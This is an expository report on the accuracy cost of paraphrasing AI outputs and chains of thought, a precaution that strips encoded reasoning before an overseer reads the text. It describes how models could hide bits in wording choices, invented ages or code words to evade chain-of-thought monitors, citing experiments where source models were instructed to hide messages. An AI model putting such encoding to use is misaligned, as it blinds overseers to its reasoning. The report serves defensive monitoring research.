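# The task-performance cost of paraphrasing model outputs and reasoning

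## Why model text is paraphrased and how the cost is measured

In AI safety, paraphrasing is a precaution in which one language model, the paraphraser, rewrites the text of another, the source model, before anyone uses that text. The paraphraser is instructed to change the wording but keep the meaning. This is done because wording can carry information that a human overseer does not see, and rewriting can destroy that information. Rewriting can also make the text less useful for its intended purpose.

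The worry mostly concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A human or automated overseer can read this reasoning and intervene if it becomes dangerous. The safety argument in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) is that if a harmful task takes more steps than a model can manage without writing them down, a monitor that reads the chain will see those steps. The argument fails if the model writes the steps in a form the monitor cannot read. This is called encoded reasoning, where the steps are carried by wording or layout rather than by what the text means to a human reader. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) lists possible ways to encode steps, including codebooks, positional rules and patterns of punctuation, spacing or capital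 letters.

A model can store information in its choice between wordings that mean the same thing. For example, it could write "The shop is open from nine to five" when an earlier sum was even and "The shop opens at nine and closes at five" when it was odd. That choice stores one bit, which the model can use later in the same text. A choice among sixteen equivalent wordings could store four bits. A paraphraser that puts every such notice into one standard form, or picks a form at random, erases the stored information without changing the stated opening hours.

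As of September 2026, nobody had observed a production model hiding its reasoning inside innocuous-looking text, according to *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026). An operator who paraphrases therefore accepts the performance loss on every text but benefits only if some text does hide something. Researchers also paraphrase as a test. If a model does just as well with its reasoning reworded, the original wording was probably not carrying hidden reasoning. In such a test, a drop in the score is the finding, but its cause is hard to identify.

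A context-free paraphraser is given only the text to rewrite, while a context-aware paraphraser is also given the question or task and told to keep what matters for it. Either kind may have to copy protected spans, such as equations, code blocks or quotations, unchanged. This prevents errors in those spans but also preserves anything hidden in them.

### Where the paraphraser stands and who reads the result

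Throughout this report, "the reader" means the person, program or model that uses the rewritten text. The damage that matters depends on the type of reader.

A finished answer may go to the person who asked, to a compiler if it is code, or to another model as instructions. Paraphrasing the answer at this stage cannot affect the source model's reasoning, which is already complete, but it can make the answer worse.

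A paraphraser can also rewrite the chain of thought partway through, so that the source model continues from a version of its reasoning that it did not write. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested this by rewriting chains up to a chosen point and sampling eight continuations from each. An operator can do the same during deployment or training. For training, Schulz describes a paraphraser whose weights stay frozen. If the source model drifts into a private dialect, the frozen paraphraser loses the meaning, the score drops, and training pushes the model back towards ordinary language. However, the source model could learn a code that survives the rewrite. One way to avoid this is to train without the paraphraser and use it only at deployment.

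Finally, developers can paraphrase training data. In distillation, one model, the student, is trained to imitate text written by another, and the developer can paraphrase that text first. The student reads the paraphrases only during training. When it later solves problems, it writes all of its own reasoning, and none of it is paraphrased. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares a student trained on the original reasoning chains with one trained on paraphrases of them.

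### The formula and its third score

The task-performance cost is the score before paraphrasing minus the score after it, on the same tasks with the same grader:

cost = P1 − P2

The notation comes from *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023), a Redwood Research study. In distillation, P1 is the score of the student model trained on the original text. The cost is in percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 87% is a cost of 3 points.

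The performance cost of paraphrasing can be negative. In *Shape of Thought*, researchers had a language model paraphrase human-written solutions, which brought the solutions closer to the style of the model being trained, and that model performed better as a result.

P1 alone is an awkward baseline because a source model that has to work a message into its answer may write a worse answer. A third score is therefore needed, that of the source model when it hides nothing. In a hypothetical case, the model scores 92% when it hides nothing, 90% when it hides a message, and 87% after its message-carrying answers are paraphrased. Paraphrasing lowers the score by 3 points, but users end up 5 points below what a model that hides nothing would have given them. The third score also shows whether a hiding scheme is realistic, since training would tend to eliminate one that greatly reduced the model's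 performance.

If a model scores 80% without encoded reasoning, 90% with it, and 81% after that reasoning is paraphrased, the 9-point drop is mostly the loss of an advantage that the overseer wanted to remove. The 80% baseline is hard to measure outside the laboratory, because an operator who only suspects a hiding scheme cannot switch it off the way researchers who built one can.

### Four causes of a fall

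Paraphraser error is a change of meaning that the paraphraser makes, such as a lost condition or an altered number. One of the sample chains that Anthropic published contains a clear example. The source model correctly computed csc 330° as −2, then wrote that it would double-check the computation. The paraphrased version of this passage begins "This is wrong," which replaces a plan to check the answer with a false claim that it is incorrect.

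Loss of useful detail is harder to see because the rewritten text can still be entirely true. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing suppresses expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", and that accuracy falls, even though they had compared 100 paraphrased chains with the originals by hand to check that the meaning survived. "Let me check" states no fact about the problem, so a human reviewer can reasonably approve a paraphrase that omits it. But reasoning models often write such phrases just before they catch a mistake.

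Reader sensitivity is a change in the reader's answer even though the rewritten text means the same as the original. Anthropic found a version of this without using a paraphraser. In an exploratory experiment, asking the model to break its thoughts into blocks lowered pass@1 (the share of problems that a single sampled attempt solves) by 7% on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that when researchers reorder the options of multiple-choice questions, the answers that change are mostly those where the model's two leading options were nearly tied. When a question whose answer changed was compared with one whose answer stayed the same, the first had the smaller gap between leading options about 85% of the time in the median case. This evidence is about option order, not paraphrase, but a near-tie ought to be just as fragile when the wording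 changes.

These last two causes overlap. A missing "wait" can count as lost detail or as only a change of style, depending on how much one includes in the meaning of a chain of thought, and von Recum and colleagues' result fits under either cause.

The overseer wants paraphrasing to lower the score only by removing encoded reasoning. In that case, the source model was getting help from the original wording, and without that help the score drops to what the legible reasoning supports.

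A fall of three points looks the same whichever of the four produced it. Liu and colleagues use a finer instrument, which compares the probability p of the model's original answer after the original chain with its probability p′ after the paraphrased one:

paraphrasability = (log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p)

A value near 0 means that the rewording hardly mattered, and values towards −1 mean that the answer depended on the wording. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.6, the value is about −0.66, although the same answer is still the most likely one and a right-or-wrong score might not change. The measure is therefore more sensitive than a right-or-wrong score, but it does not identify the cause of a drop, because unfamiliar text can also lower the probability. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each model they trained to encode with a baseline of the same architecture without that training. They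 assume, but cannot verify, that the baseline reasons in plain text.

An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because the model may not rely on hidden patterns or the paraphraser may have failed to break them. A commenter raised this problem in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*. For example, a paraphraser that always swapped numbered and bulleted lists would leave any code based on list type intact. The study's author accepted the concern but argued that if the paraphraser broke at least a fifth of the links between layout and content, encoded reasoning accounts for at most about five times the observed gap in scores. That bound depends on the one-fifth figure, which is a judgement from reading the paraphrases.

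Two controls can help explain why performance falls after paraphrasing. Checking each paraphrase against its original, without looking at the reader's answer, isolates the paraphraser's errors. Paraphrasing text from a model that has no incentive or training to encode reasoning shows roughly how much paraphrasing ordinarily lowers performance. Only a drop larger than that might be due to encoded reasoning.

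### What each grader misses

The cost also depends on who or what awards the score. Four graders are in common use.

| Grader | What it scores | Damage it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Judged win rate | The share of comparisons in which a judge, usually a model, prefers the answer to a fixed reference answer | Errors in fluent prose: an altered number or a dropped condition that the judge does not check |
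| Exact match | Agreement between the final answer and an answer key | Everything wrong in the text around the final answer |
| Unit tests | What a program does on a chosen set of inputs | Faults on other inputs; misleading comments; code that has become hard to maintain |
| Expert review | The meaning, as a specialist understands it | Rare errors outside the sample; changes of wording that only a model or program reacts to |

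Win rates and exact match can each miss errors that the other could catch. Roger and Greenblatt, for example, ignored the final answers to their mathematics problems and had a judge compare the apparent quality of the reasoning, so a rewrite could change the final answer without lowering its win rate. An exact-match grader checks only the final answer, so it would record no loss if a paraphraser ruined a proof but copied the last line correctly.

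Grading can also show damage where there is none. A judge may prefer the livelier of two equivalent texts, and a strict answer key may reject 0.5 where it expects 1/2. This is why the comparison requires the same grader before and after paraphrasing. Anthropic used exact match except in one experiment, on models with an empty chain of thought. There it used a slightly more permissive grader and warned that a consistent one would have given a slightly lower score.

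Expert review is the method most likely to catch a paraphrase that changes "may" to "must", but experts are slow and expensive, so samples are small. If a paraphraser corrupts 1% of texts, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no corrupted texts.

### Net and gross change: an invented example

In a made-up example, a source model attempts 1,000 problems and gets 900 right. A paraphraser then rewrites all the chains of thought, the model continues from the rewritten versions, and an exact-match grader scores the new answers. The paraphraser corrupts 27 of the 900 chains of thought that had led to correct answers.

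| What happened | Problems | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted text, answer turns wrong | 18 | −1.8 points |
| Corrupted text, answer still right | 9 | none |
| Faithful rewrite, answer turns wrong | 17 | −1.7 points |
| Wrong answer becomes right | 5 | +0.5 points |

The model now gets 870 problems right, so P1 is 90.0%, P2 is 87.0% and the net cost is 3.0 points. The gross change is larger because 35 answers went from right to wrong and 5 went from wrong to right, for a total of 40. The net figure is enough for a user who cares about the average, but the gross figure matters to someone who relies on one particular answer.

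Even if the paraphraser corrupted nothing and the 18 answers stayed right, 17 losses and 5 repairs would remain, a cost of 1.2 points. Those 17 losses could come from missing detail, reader sensitivity or encoded reasoning that the rewrite removed. The cost excludes the 9 corrupted texts with right answers, though each would give a human reader a false statement.

Using the same problems on both sides also makes the estimate much more precise. With the 40 changes paired problem by problem, the 95% interval around the 3.0 points is about 1.8 to 4.2. Two separate sets of 1,000 problems with the same scores would give about 0.2 to 5.8, which barely excludes zero.

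Some of the 40 changes might be due to chance, since a model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same text. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of irrelevant material added to the context, measured how consistently such per-question changes repeat by correlating two random halves of the data. For Mistral-Large-3, the correlation was 0.87 or higher on three of four benchmarks, so the same questions were affected each time. For gpt-oss-120b, it was only 0.22 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, so most of the apparent changes there were noise. A paraphrasing experiment needs an equivalent control in which the reader also gets the original text several times, and only changes beyond that background variation are attributed to the paraphrase.

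## Rewriting finished answers, with and without sight of the question

Roger and Greenblatt first measured this cost in a 2023 experiment. They mainly wanted to know how much hidden information survives a rewrite, but they also measured quality because a paraphraser that spoils the answers is no use as a safeguard. They used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are long superseded, so their percentages don't describe any system that people would deploy today. Their two paraphrasing instructions and the baselines they compared the paraphraser with are still useful for thinking about newer systems.

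### An 8% loss on open-ended requests

Roger and Greenblatt drew 256 instructions at random from AlpacaEval, a varied collection of the kind of instructions people give a chatbot, many of them open-ended. They also used 254 multiple-choice algebra word problems from AQUA-RAT. GPT-3.5-Turbo did all the paraphrasing, including that of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 also judged the win rate before and after the rewrite.

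On AlpacaEval, paraphrasing reduced the win rate by 8%, even though these answers contained no hidden message. On AQUA-RAT, the loss was very small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Roger and Greenblatt do not specify whether the 8% is in percentage points or relative to the starting win rate, but the difference is small at high win rates. For example, a 90% win rate would fall to 82% or 82.8%, a net loss of about 20 wins across the 256 answers in either case.

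The loss was 8% both when GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased GPT-4's answers and when it paraphrased its own. In the second case, the same model wrote the answer and the paraphrase, so neither a weaker paraphraser nor a judge's preference for GPT-4's style can fully explain the loss. More probably, part of an open-ended answer's appeal comes from its layout, examples and phrasing, which may get worse when the paraphraser is told to change the format and phrasing. Roger and Greenblatt expected maths explanations to survive paraphrasing better because they depend more on a few insights, which the paraphraser only has to pick out and restate.

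Roger and Greenblatt left the final answers out of the AQUA-RAT scoring because a rewrite can too easily preserve a letter from A to E. The small loss on AQUA-RAT therefore means only that the rewritten explanations still looked convincing.

It is also unclear which model wrote the AQUA-RAT reference answers that those explanations were compared with. In their description of the dataset, Roger and Greenblatt say it was GPT-3.5-Turbo and give its version, sampling temperature and prompt. In their definition of the score, they say the references for both datasets came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The more detailed description is probably correct, but nothing in the paper confirms it. The choice of reference model matters because a win rate can miss damage when the references are weak. GPT-3.5-Turbo should win about half of its comparisons against its own answers, so even slight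 damage would turn some wins into losses. Against a much weaker model, a damaged answer may still win, leaving the score unchanged. The AlpacaEval references certainly came from text-davinci-003, so the 8% may understate how many answers got worse.

In return for this loss, context-aware paraphrasing and a penalty for odd-looking answers together limited hidden information to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text, enough to pick out one of eight prearranged messages.

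Roger and Greenblatt guessed how paraphrasing would affect performance on other tasks, but did not test them. They thought the loss could be negligible where a large model is useful because it produces legible insights, such as in medicine, planning, programming and law. They expected a real loss for poetry and for edits meant to make a text clearer, because the exact wording is the product.

### The two instructions

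Both of their paraphrasers were GPT-3.5-Turbo with a short instruction, and the instructions differ in only a few places.

| | Context-free | Context-aware |
|---|---|---|
| What the paraphraser sees | The answer | The question and the answer |
| What it must change | Format and phrasing | Format and phrasing |
| What it must keep | "all information given by the text" | Information "relevant to following the instruction/question" |
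| What it must ignore | Nothing | "any other information given by the user" |

In these instructions, "the user" means the author of the answer, because the answer reaches the paraphraser as if a user had typed it. Neither instruction covers tone, length, degree of certainty, or what to do if the answer contains a mistake.

In an invented example, someone asks whether they may take a dog on the Sunday ferry to Farley. The source model replies, "Happy to help on day 17 of spring! Dogs travel free if they stay on the open deck. The ferry dates from 1987. The crew closes the deck in high winds."

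| Sentence | Context-free paraphraser | Context-aware paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Happy to help on day 17 of spring! | Keeps it, including the 17 | Drops it |
| Dogs travel free if they stay on the open deck. | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| The ferry dates from 1987. | Keeps it, including the year | Drops it |
| The crew closes the deck in high winds. | Keeps it | May drop it |

A paraphraser that must keep all information has to keep the 17 and the 1987, whether they are harmless clutter or stand for something else. The context-aware paraphraser removes them, which makes it the better safeguard. It might also remove the sentence about high winds, which does not mention dogs. But dogs have to stay on the deck, so the reader needs that sentence to know whether the dog can travel on a windy day. To see that it is relevant, the paraphraser has to combine it with an earlier sentence, which takes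 a little reasoning about the question.

### Is it paraphrasing or answering afresh?

A paraphraser that sees the question could ignore the answer it receives and write its own. The operator would then be paying for a strong source model but getting a weak paraphraser's answer. This would remove any hidden messages from the source model, along with everything else it had contributed.

Roger and Greenblatt tested this on AQUA-RAT, where GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. The quantity of interest is how much of GPT-4's lead survives the rewrite:

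share of the lead kept = (win rate of the rewrite − win rate of the weak model) / (win rate of the strong model − win rate of the weak model)

In a made-up example where the weak model wins 50% of comparisons and the strong model wins 80%, a rewrite that wins 77% keeps 90% of the strong model's lead. A paraphraser that answers every question from scratch keeps none of it. But a high share wouldn't prove that the rewrite preserved GPT-4's reasoning, because the paraphraser might take only the final answer and invent the explanation. The researchers therefore built four alternatives that use GPT-4's final answer and discard its reasoning.

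| Baseline | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Reasoning removed | GPT-4's final answer alone |
| Constant reasoning | The same stock text for every problem, then GPT-4's final answer |
| Reasoning regenerated | GPT-3.5-Turbo's own reasoning, with GPT-4's final answer put in place of its own |
| Regenerated with a hint | New reasoning that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote after seeing GPT-4's final answer |

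The version with a hint is the most demanding comparison. In the plain regenerated version, the reasoning may lead to one option while the last line names another, and a judge can spot the mismatch. With the hint, GPT-3.5-Turbo can write an explanation that leads to the right option. If the context-aware paraphrase had done no better than this, that would have suggested it used only GPT-4's final answer.

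The context-aware paraphrase outperformed all four baselines and kept almost all of GPT-4's lead, so on these problems the paraphraser was passing on GPT-4's reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt did not repeat the test on AlpacaEval because the two models' win rates there were too close together to measure how much of the lead a paraphrase kept. The objection is therefore unanswered for open-ended requests, where paraphrasing also measurably hurt performance.

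An average can also hide individual cases where the paraphraser substitutes its own answer, and the paper's sample rewrites give mixed evidence of this. One request asked for a password of at least ten characters. The source model, which had been instructed to hide a six-character message, offered the message itself as the password. The context-aware paraphraser was given the ten-character requirement, yet it repeated the six-character password and even mentioned its length, which a model answering the question afresh would be unlikely to do.

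The other case is a probability question about drawing a king and then a heart from a shuffled deck. The source model multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphraser corrected the product to 1/208 in both the working and the conclusion. That answer is still wrong, because a deck has four kings, so the chance of drawing one first is 4/52 and the correct answer is 1/52. An exact-match grader would mark both versions wrong and record no change. But a person reading the original could have noticed the multiplication error and stopped trusting the answer, and the rewrite removes that warning sign. An overseer who sees only the rewrite would also underestimate how often the source model makes mistakes.

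The paraphraser did not need the question for that correction, since both factors were in the answer, so a context-free paraphraser might have made it too. Planting known mistakes in a set of answers and counting how many each type of paraphraser silently repairs would be a more direct test than win rates.

### How each type goes wrong

A paraphraser that doesn't see the question keeps all the content the source model wrote, relevant or not. In one of the hiding schemes that Roger and Greenblatt built, the model began each answer by giving itself an invented age from 0 to 63, which encoded the hidden message. A paraphraser told to keep all information would keep that age, along with any filler, so the extra processing doesn't make the answer shorter.

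Ambiguity is the more serious risk for the reader. Suppose an answer reads "Drop the last table before you run the script." If the question was about a database, "drop" means delete. A paraphraser that sees only the answer might write "Leave out the last table", and the user would keep data they had been told to delete. If the question was about a report, the paraphraser could make the opposite mistake and write "delete" where the answer meant "leave out". Short answers are especially prone to this problem. Without the question, a paraphraser can't tell what "Yes, but only the second one" refers to, so if told to change the phrasing, it has to guess or leave the sentence almost as it was.

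A paraphraser that sees the question can tell what "drop" and "the second one" mean. But it can also use the question to misjudge which sentences matter and cut ones the user needs, as in the ferry example. It is most likely to cut sentences that are only indirectly relevant, such as exceptions, warnings about unusual cases, and answers to a problem the user had not thought to mention. User complaints would reveal few of these losses, because users would not know what had been removed.

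The question can also leak into the rewrite. In the published samples, a rewrite of the probability answer and one of the password answer both open by restating what the user wants, whereas the originals began with a simple offer of help. These additions are harmless, but they suggest that the paraphraser had slipped into the assistant's role, where it would start adding content of its own.

Either type of rewriting may alter how certain a statement sounds. Roger and Greenblatt include a context-aware rewrite of an answer on the benefits of exercise. It keeps all ten points in their original order but drops a qualification from at least six of them. In the original, weight-bearing exercise "can help strengthen bones" and exercise "can reduce" the risk of chronic disease; in the rewrite, it strengthens bones and lowers the risk. The change is slight for general health advice, but dropping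 qualifications would be dangerous in a drug leaflet. A judge that compares whole answers might even prefer the firmer version, so a win rate could reward this habit.

Roger and Greenblatt do not say which of the two instructions produced the 8% loss on AlpacaEval. The case for the context-aware version therefore rests on what it removes and on its ability to use the question. The evidence that it loses content by omission still comes mostly from reasoning and sample texts.

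### What newer models lose

In recent measurements, the performance lost by rewriting a finished answer ranges from none to serious. Most of the variation comes from the grader and from how radically the rewriter is told to change the answer.

*Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) reports the mildest results. It tested four open-weight models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on 198 questions from GPQA. Each model wrote a visible solution, reworked it to carry a hidden message, and then paraphrased the result without being told which code to look for. The accuracies below are for the final answers just before and after that paraphrase.

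| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | GPQA before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.4% | 92.6% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95.0% | 95.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 96.4% | 96.4% | 85.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 93.0% | 93.0% | 80.3% |

Seven of the eight comparisons show no loss in performance. In the eighth, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell by 2.8 points, or 14 problems. The rewrite changed 15 of its answers, so 14 right answers became wrong and none were corrected. Zhou and May count a solution with no recognisable final answer as wrong, so the paraphraser may have introduced errors into some of those 14 solutions and only omitted or garbled the last line in others.

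These figures come from exact-match grading, so they are good evidence of how much rewriting matters to a program that reads only the final answer, but weak evidence of how much it matters to a student who wants to learn from the solution.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, looked at the body of the text and found much more damage. Their source model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, summarised loan applications for a second reader who would decide on the loan without seeing the application. The same base model paraphrased the summaries under one of two instructions. The light version, adapted from Anthropic's prompt for maths reasoning, told the paraphraser to keep the same structure and every detail. The aggressive version told it to assume that hidden information might be anywhere in the wording, sentence boundaries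 or layout, and to restructure freely while keeping all facts, figures and degrees of uncertainty.

A model compared 600 originals with their paraphrases under each instruction. It judged that the light rewrite had preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. Some of the errors in the aggressive rewrites were plain:

- "$11,457" became "more than $11,000", or vanished.
- Annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742, an error by a factor of twelve.
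- "12 years" became "a decade and a half".
- "Full-time" became "permanent", which is a different fact about a job.

Some rewrites also added claims that were not in the original. These errors occurred even though the instruction explicitly required the paraphraser to preserve every figure. The judge in this comparison was the same base model that wrote the paraphrases, so it may have missed errors it is prone to make itself, and the 84% could be too high.

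The difference between the two instructions is consistent with how much each changed the text. Depending on the set of summaries, 27% to 54% of the word pairs in the light rewrites were new, against 68% to 84% in the aggressive ones. The link is looser within the aggressive rewrites. The set with the most new wording had the worst preservation, at 76%, but the set with the least new wording had the second worst, at 81%. The amount of rewording is therefore only a rough guide to the risk of losing facts, and the facts still need checking.

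To test whether such errors mattered, Anwar and colleagues gave a decision model 2,000 summaries with no hidden content, first as written and then paraphrased. They had set the outcomes so that an applicant's finances predicted the right decision only about 70% of the time, and the decision model came close to that limit on the original summaries.

| Summaries | Correct overall | Correct when the right decision was to accept | Correct when it was to reject |
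|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Light rewrite | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive rewrite | 66% | 74% | 59% |

The aggressive rewrite lowered overall accuracy by 3 points. Guessing would be right half the time, and the original summaries raised accuracy only 19 points above that, so the rewrite removed about a sixth of the gain. The model also became better at recognising applicants it should accept but 8 points worse at recognising those it should reject. A lender would care much more about this shift than about the 3 points. Anwar and colleagues attribute it to vagueness, because rejections depend on specific negative facts, such as expenses above income, and a rewrite that blurs the figures makes every applicant look safer.

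Their own results also give some reason to doubt their view that damaged content alone caused the drop. They had trained the decision model on 1,500 summaries in their original style. When they tested it on another set of summaries, which were longer and more hedged than its training examples, it accepted applicants regardless of their finances, and its accuracy was 48%. Asking it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding raised the accuracy to 65%. An unfamiliar style could therefore make the model lean towards acceptance in the same way, even if the paraphrase kept every figure. The 3-point drop probably reflects both paraphrasing errors and the decision model's sensitivity to style, but this experiment cannot separate their effects.

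Paraphrasing into the style that the reader knows recovered 17 points, while paraphrasing away from that style may have lost some. Both loan paraphrasers were context-free, meaning that neither knew a lending decision would follow. A context-aware paraphraser might have taken care to preserve the exact size of a deficit, but it would also have known which facts decide the outcome, and so would have been better able to bias it.

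### Training a paraphraser for the task

All the paraphrasers so far were general models given an instruction. Roger and Greenblatt left training specialised ones to others, and Anwar and colleagues have since tried it on reasoning about a simple puzzle. The model is told which side a coin starts on and whether each of up to eight flips landed on the same or a different side, and it has to work out the final side. They had trained the source model to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails, and the paraphraser had to turn this into plain language.

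They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. Two readers served as the test. One was the source model, which knew the code words. The other was an outsider, a similar model that did not. Both answered from the paraphrased reasoning, and the reward had a part for closing the gap between them and a part for protecting the source model's performance:

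gap term = −[(r − r₀) − (s − s₀)]

drop term = −max(0, b − r)

Here r is 1 if the source model answers correctly from the paraphrase and 0 otherwise, and s is the same for the outsider. r₀ and s₀ are the same scores when each reader has no reasoning to read, and b is the source model's score with the original reasoning. A third term deducts a point for bad formatting. When both readers fail without any reasoning and the source model succeeds with the original, the possible rewrites score as follows.

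| What the rewrite does | Gap term | Drop term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates the code words, and both readers succeed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the code words, and only the source model succeeds | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Destroys the reasoning, and both readers fail | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Helps the outsider but confuses the source model | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The drop term rules out the easy solution of removing all content to get rid of the hidden content. Its weakness, shown in the last row, is that a rewrite that ruins the source model's answer incurs no overall penalty if it helps the outsider.

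This weakness did no visible harm in the experiment. Before paraphrasing, the original reasoning had raised the source model's accuracy by 52 points and the outsider's by only about 4. Anwar and colleagues found that the trained paraphraser greatly increased the outsider's gain from the reasoning, preserved the source model's gain, and nearly eliminated the gap between them. A control paraphraser trained on the drop and formatting terms alone did not achieve this. In the published samples it copied the code words almost verbatim, which fits its reward, since leaving a text unchanged is the safest way to avoid damaging it.

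In its samples, the trained paraphraser turned a step such as "Flip 1: Different side → Moon" into "Flip 1: Tails (T)". The translation is right, but it drops the reason for the step, so a person checking the puzzle has to go back to the question to see why the coin is on tails. The reward depended only on whether the two readers got the final answer right, so it did not measure this loss.

Anwar and colleagues describe the penalty as applying whenever the source model's answer changes, but their formula applies it only when a right answer becomes wrong. A paraphraser trained this way could learn to correct the source model's mistakes without penalty, because the original reasoning lists every flip as "same" or "different", which is nearly all that the puzzle requires. Its accuracy would look excellent, but an operator who wants a faithful account of the source model's reasoning would need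 a penalty for changes in both directions.

The result comes from a 3-billion-parameter paraphraser on a toy task with four known code words. Longer answers can lose content in many more ways without any change to the final line. Other work instructs the paraphraser to make the source model's reasoning strategy, as well as its wording, more generic. Zhou and May found that this removes much more hidden information, but they report no task accuracy for such rewrites.

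### How weak the paraphraser may be

Using the best available model as the paraphraser can reduce errors, but it may be less safe, because a model capable enough to understand a hidden message might also pass it on. Roger and Greenblatt therefore assumed that a trustworthy paraphraser has to be weaker than the source model. They thought quality could still be high because rewriting an answer is often easier than producing it.

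They distinguished two ways in which a weak paraphraser can fail. First, it may understand the text but be unable to write a good alternative. If the source model illustrates an abstract idea with a clever and unusual example, the choice of example could itself carry a message, and a weaker model may be unable to invent a different one that is equally good. It must then keep the example, along with any message, or substitute a worse one. Second, it may not understand the text well enough to tell which changes are safe, such as whether two function calls in a program can be swapped. One remedy they proposed is to penalise the source model for text that is hard to paraphrase, for instance by rewarding it for using the standard textbook example. This makes paraphrasing easier but gives a worse answer to a user who wanted an original example.

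The available measurements suggest that the damage so far has depended more on the paraphraser's instructions than on whether it was weaker than the source model. Paraphrasing by GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered AlpacaEval scores as much for its own answers as for GPT-4's, and it preserved almost all of GPT-4's lead on AQUA-RAT. In the loan experiment, the paraphraser and the source model shared a base model, yet the aggressive rewrite still damaged about one summary in six.

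This evidence covers gaps of one model generation or none. Roger and Greenblatt warned that the gap could become much wider if the strongest models in use become far more capable than the strongest model that people still trust to be incapable of hiding messages. A paraphraser several generations behind might be given proofs, diagnoses or plans that it cannot follow, and would have to either copy them or make them worse. They regarded this as a problem that their method cannot predict, and results from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 cannot be used to estimate how much performance would be lost.

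A weaker paraphraser adds little to the price. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's output added only 5%. The delay was proportionally larger. GPT-3.5-Turbo was about twice as fast as GPT-4, so rewriting a 20-second answer at the same length added about 10 seconds. If the paraphraser needs the complete answer before it starts, the user also waits the full 20 seconds for the first word. These ratios depend on the pair of models. When a model paraphrases its own output, as in the experiments of Zhou and May, the writing time and the cost of generated text both roughly double.

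## Errors that paraphrasers introduce into mathematics

The most obvious errors in the paraphrased loan summaries were altered numbers. Mathematical prose contains numbers too, but much of its meaning depends on small words such as "if", "some" and "at least", which a paraphraser may treat as matters of style. A single exception makes a general mathematical claim false, so a small change in wording that would be harmless in an essay can make a theorem false.

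These slips are easy to make because everyday English blurs the same distinctions. A parent who says "you can have ice cream if you finish your peas" usually also means "and no ice cream if you don't." In a theorem, "if" states an implication in only one direction. The invented examples below show six features that a rewording can easily change.

| Feature | Original | Faithful rewording | Unfaithful rewording |
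|---|---|---|---|
| Order of "for every" and "there is" | For every real number there is a larger integer. | Whatever real number you pick, some integer exceeds it. | Some integer exceeds every real number. |
| "If" or "if and only if" | If 4 divides n, then n is even. | Every multiple of 4 is even. | n is even exactly when 4 divides it. |
| Strict or weak inequality | x² ≥ 0 for every real x. | The square of a real number is never negative. | The square of a real number is always positive. |
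| Domain of a variable | n² ≥ n for every integer n. | No integer exceeds its own square. | No number exceeds its own square. |
| Sign | x − y = −3 | x is 3 less than y. | x and y differ by 3. |
| Units | The car travels at 20 metres per second. | The car travels at 72 kilometres per hour. | The car travels at 20 kilometres per hour. |

Six is even but isn't a multiple of 4, the square of 0 isn't positive, and ½ is larger than its square, ¼. The sign example is milder because "x and y differ by 3" is still true, but it no longer shows which number is larger, and a later step may depend on that. In a proof, weakening one line can undermine the next. If "x > 0" becomes "x ≥ 0" and the author then divides by x, the division is no longer justified, although the author made no mistake.

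By convention, "if" in a definition means "if and only if", as in "a number is even if 2 divides it", while in a theorem it states only one direction. A paraphraser therefore has to recognise whether a sentence is a definition or a theorem before it can safely restructure it. Telling it to copy every "if" unchanged would not fully solve this problem. Protecting equations from edits helps preserve signs and inequalities, but the conditions are often in the words around the equations.

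### Seven false rewordings out of fifteen

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, measured how often a model makes such errors. They took theorems from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics verified by the proof checker Lean. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reworded each theorem in about six ways, such as swapping the sides of a comparison, unpacking a definition or changing the connective, with instructions to "preserve exact logical content and truth value". Lean had not verified the rewordings, so they needed separate checks.

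Two people annotated a sample of 30 items. GPT-4o had to change the connective in 15 of them, and 7 of those 15 were false. With so few items, the 95% interval for the proportion of false items runs from about 25% to 70%. The task also made the error more likely, because GPT-4o had to replace the word that fixes the direction of the theorem, whereas an ordinary paraphraser can keep "if".

The error rate over all kinds of rewording was much lower. Thomas and Thomas flagged 11 of the 316 rewordings in their main set, or 3.5%, and in one appendix they describe only five as confirmed and six as borderline. Even 3.5% matters for long texts. If a proof contained 20 reworded statements and errors occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one false statement would be about 51%. Newer paraphrasers may well do better than GPT-4o.

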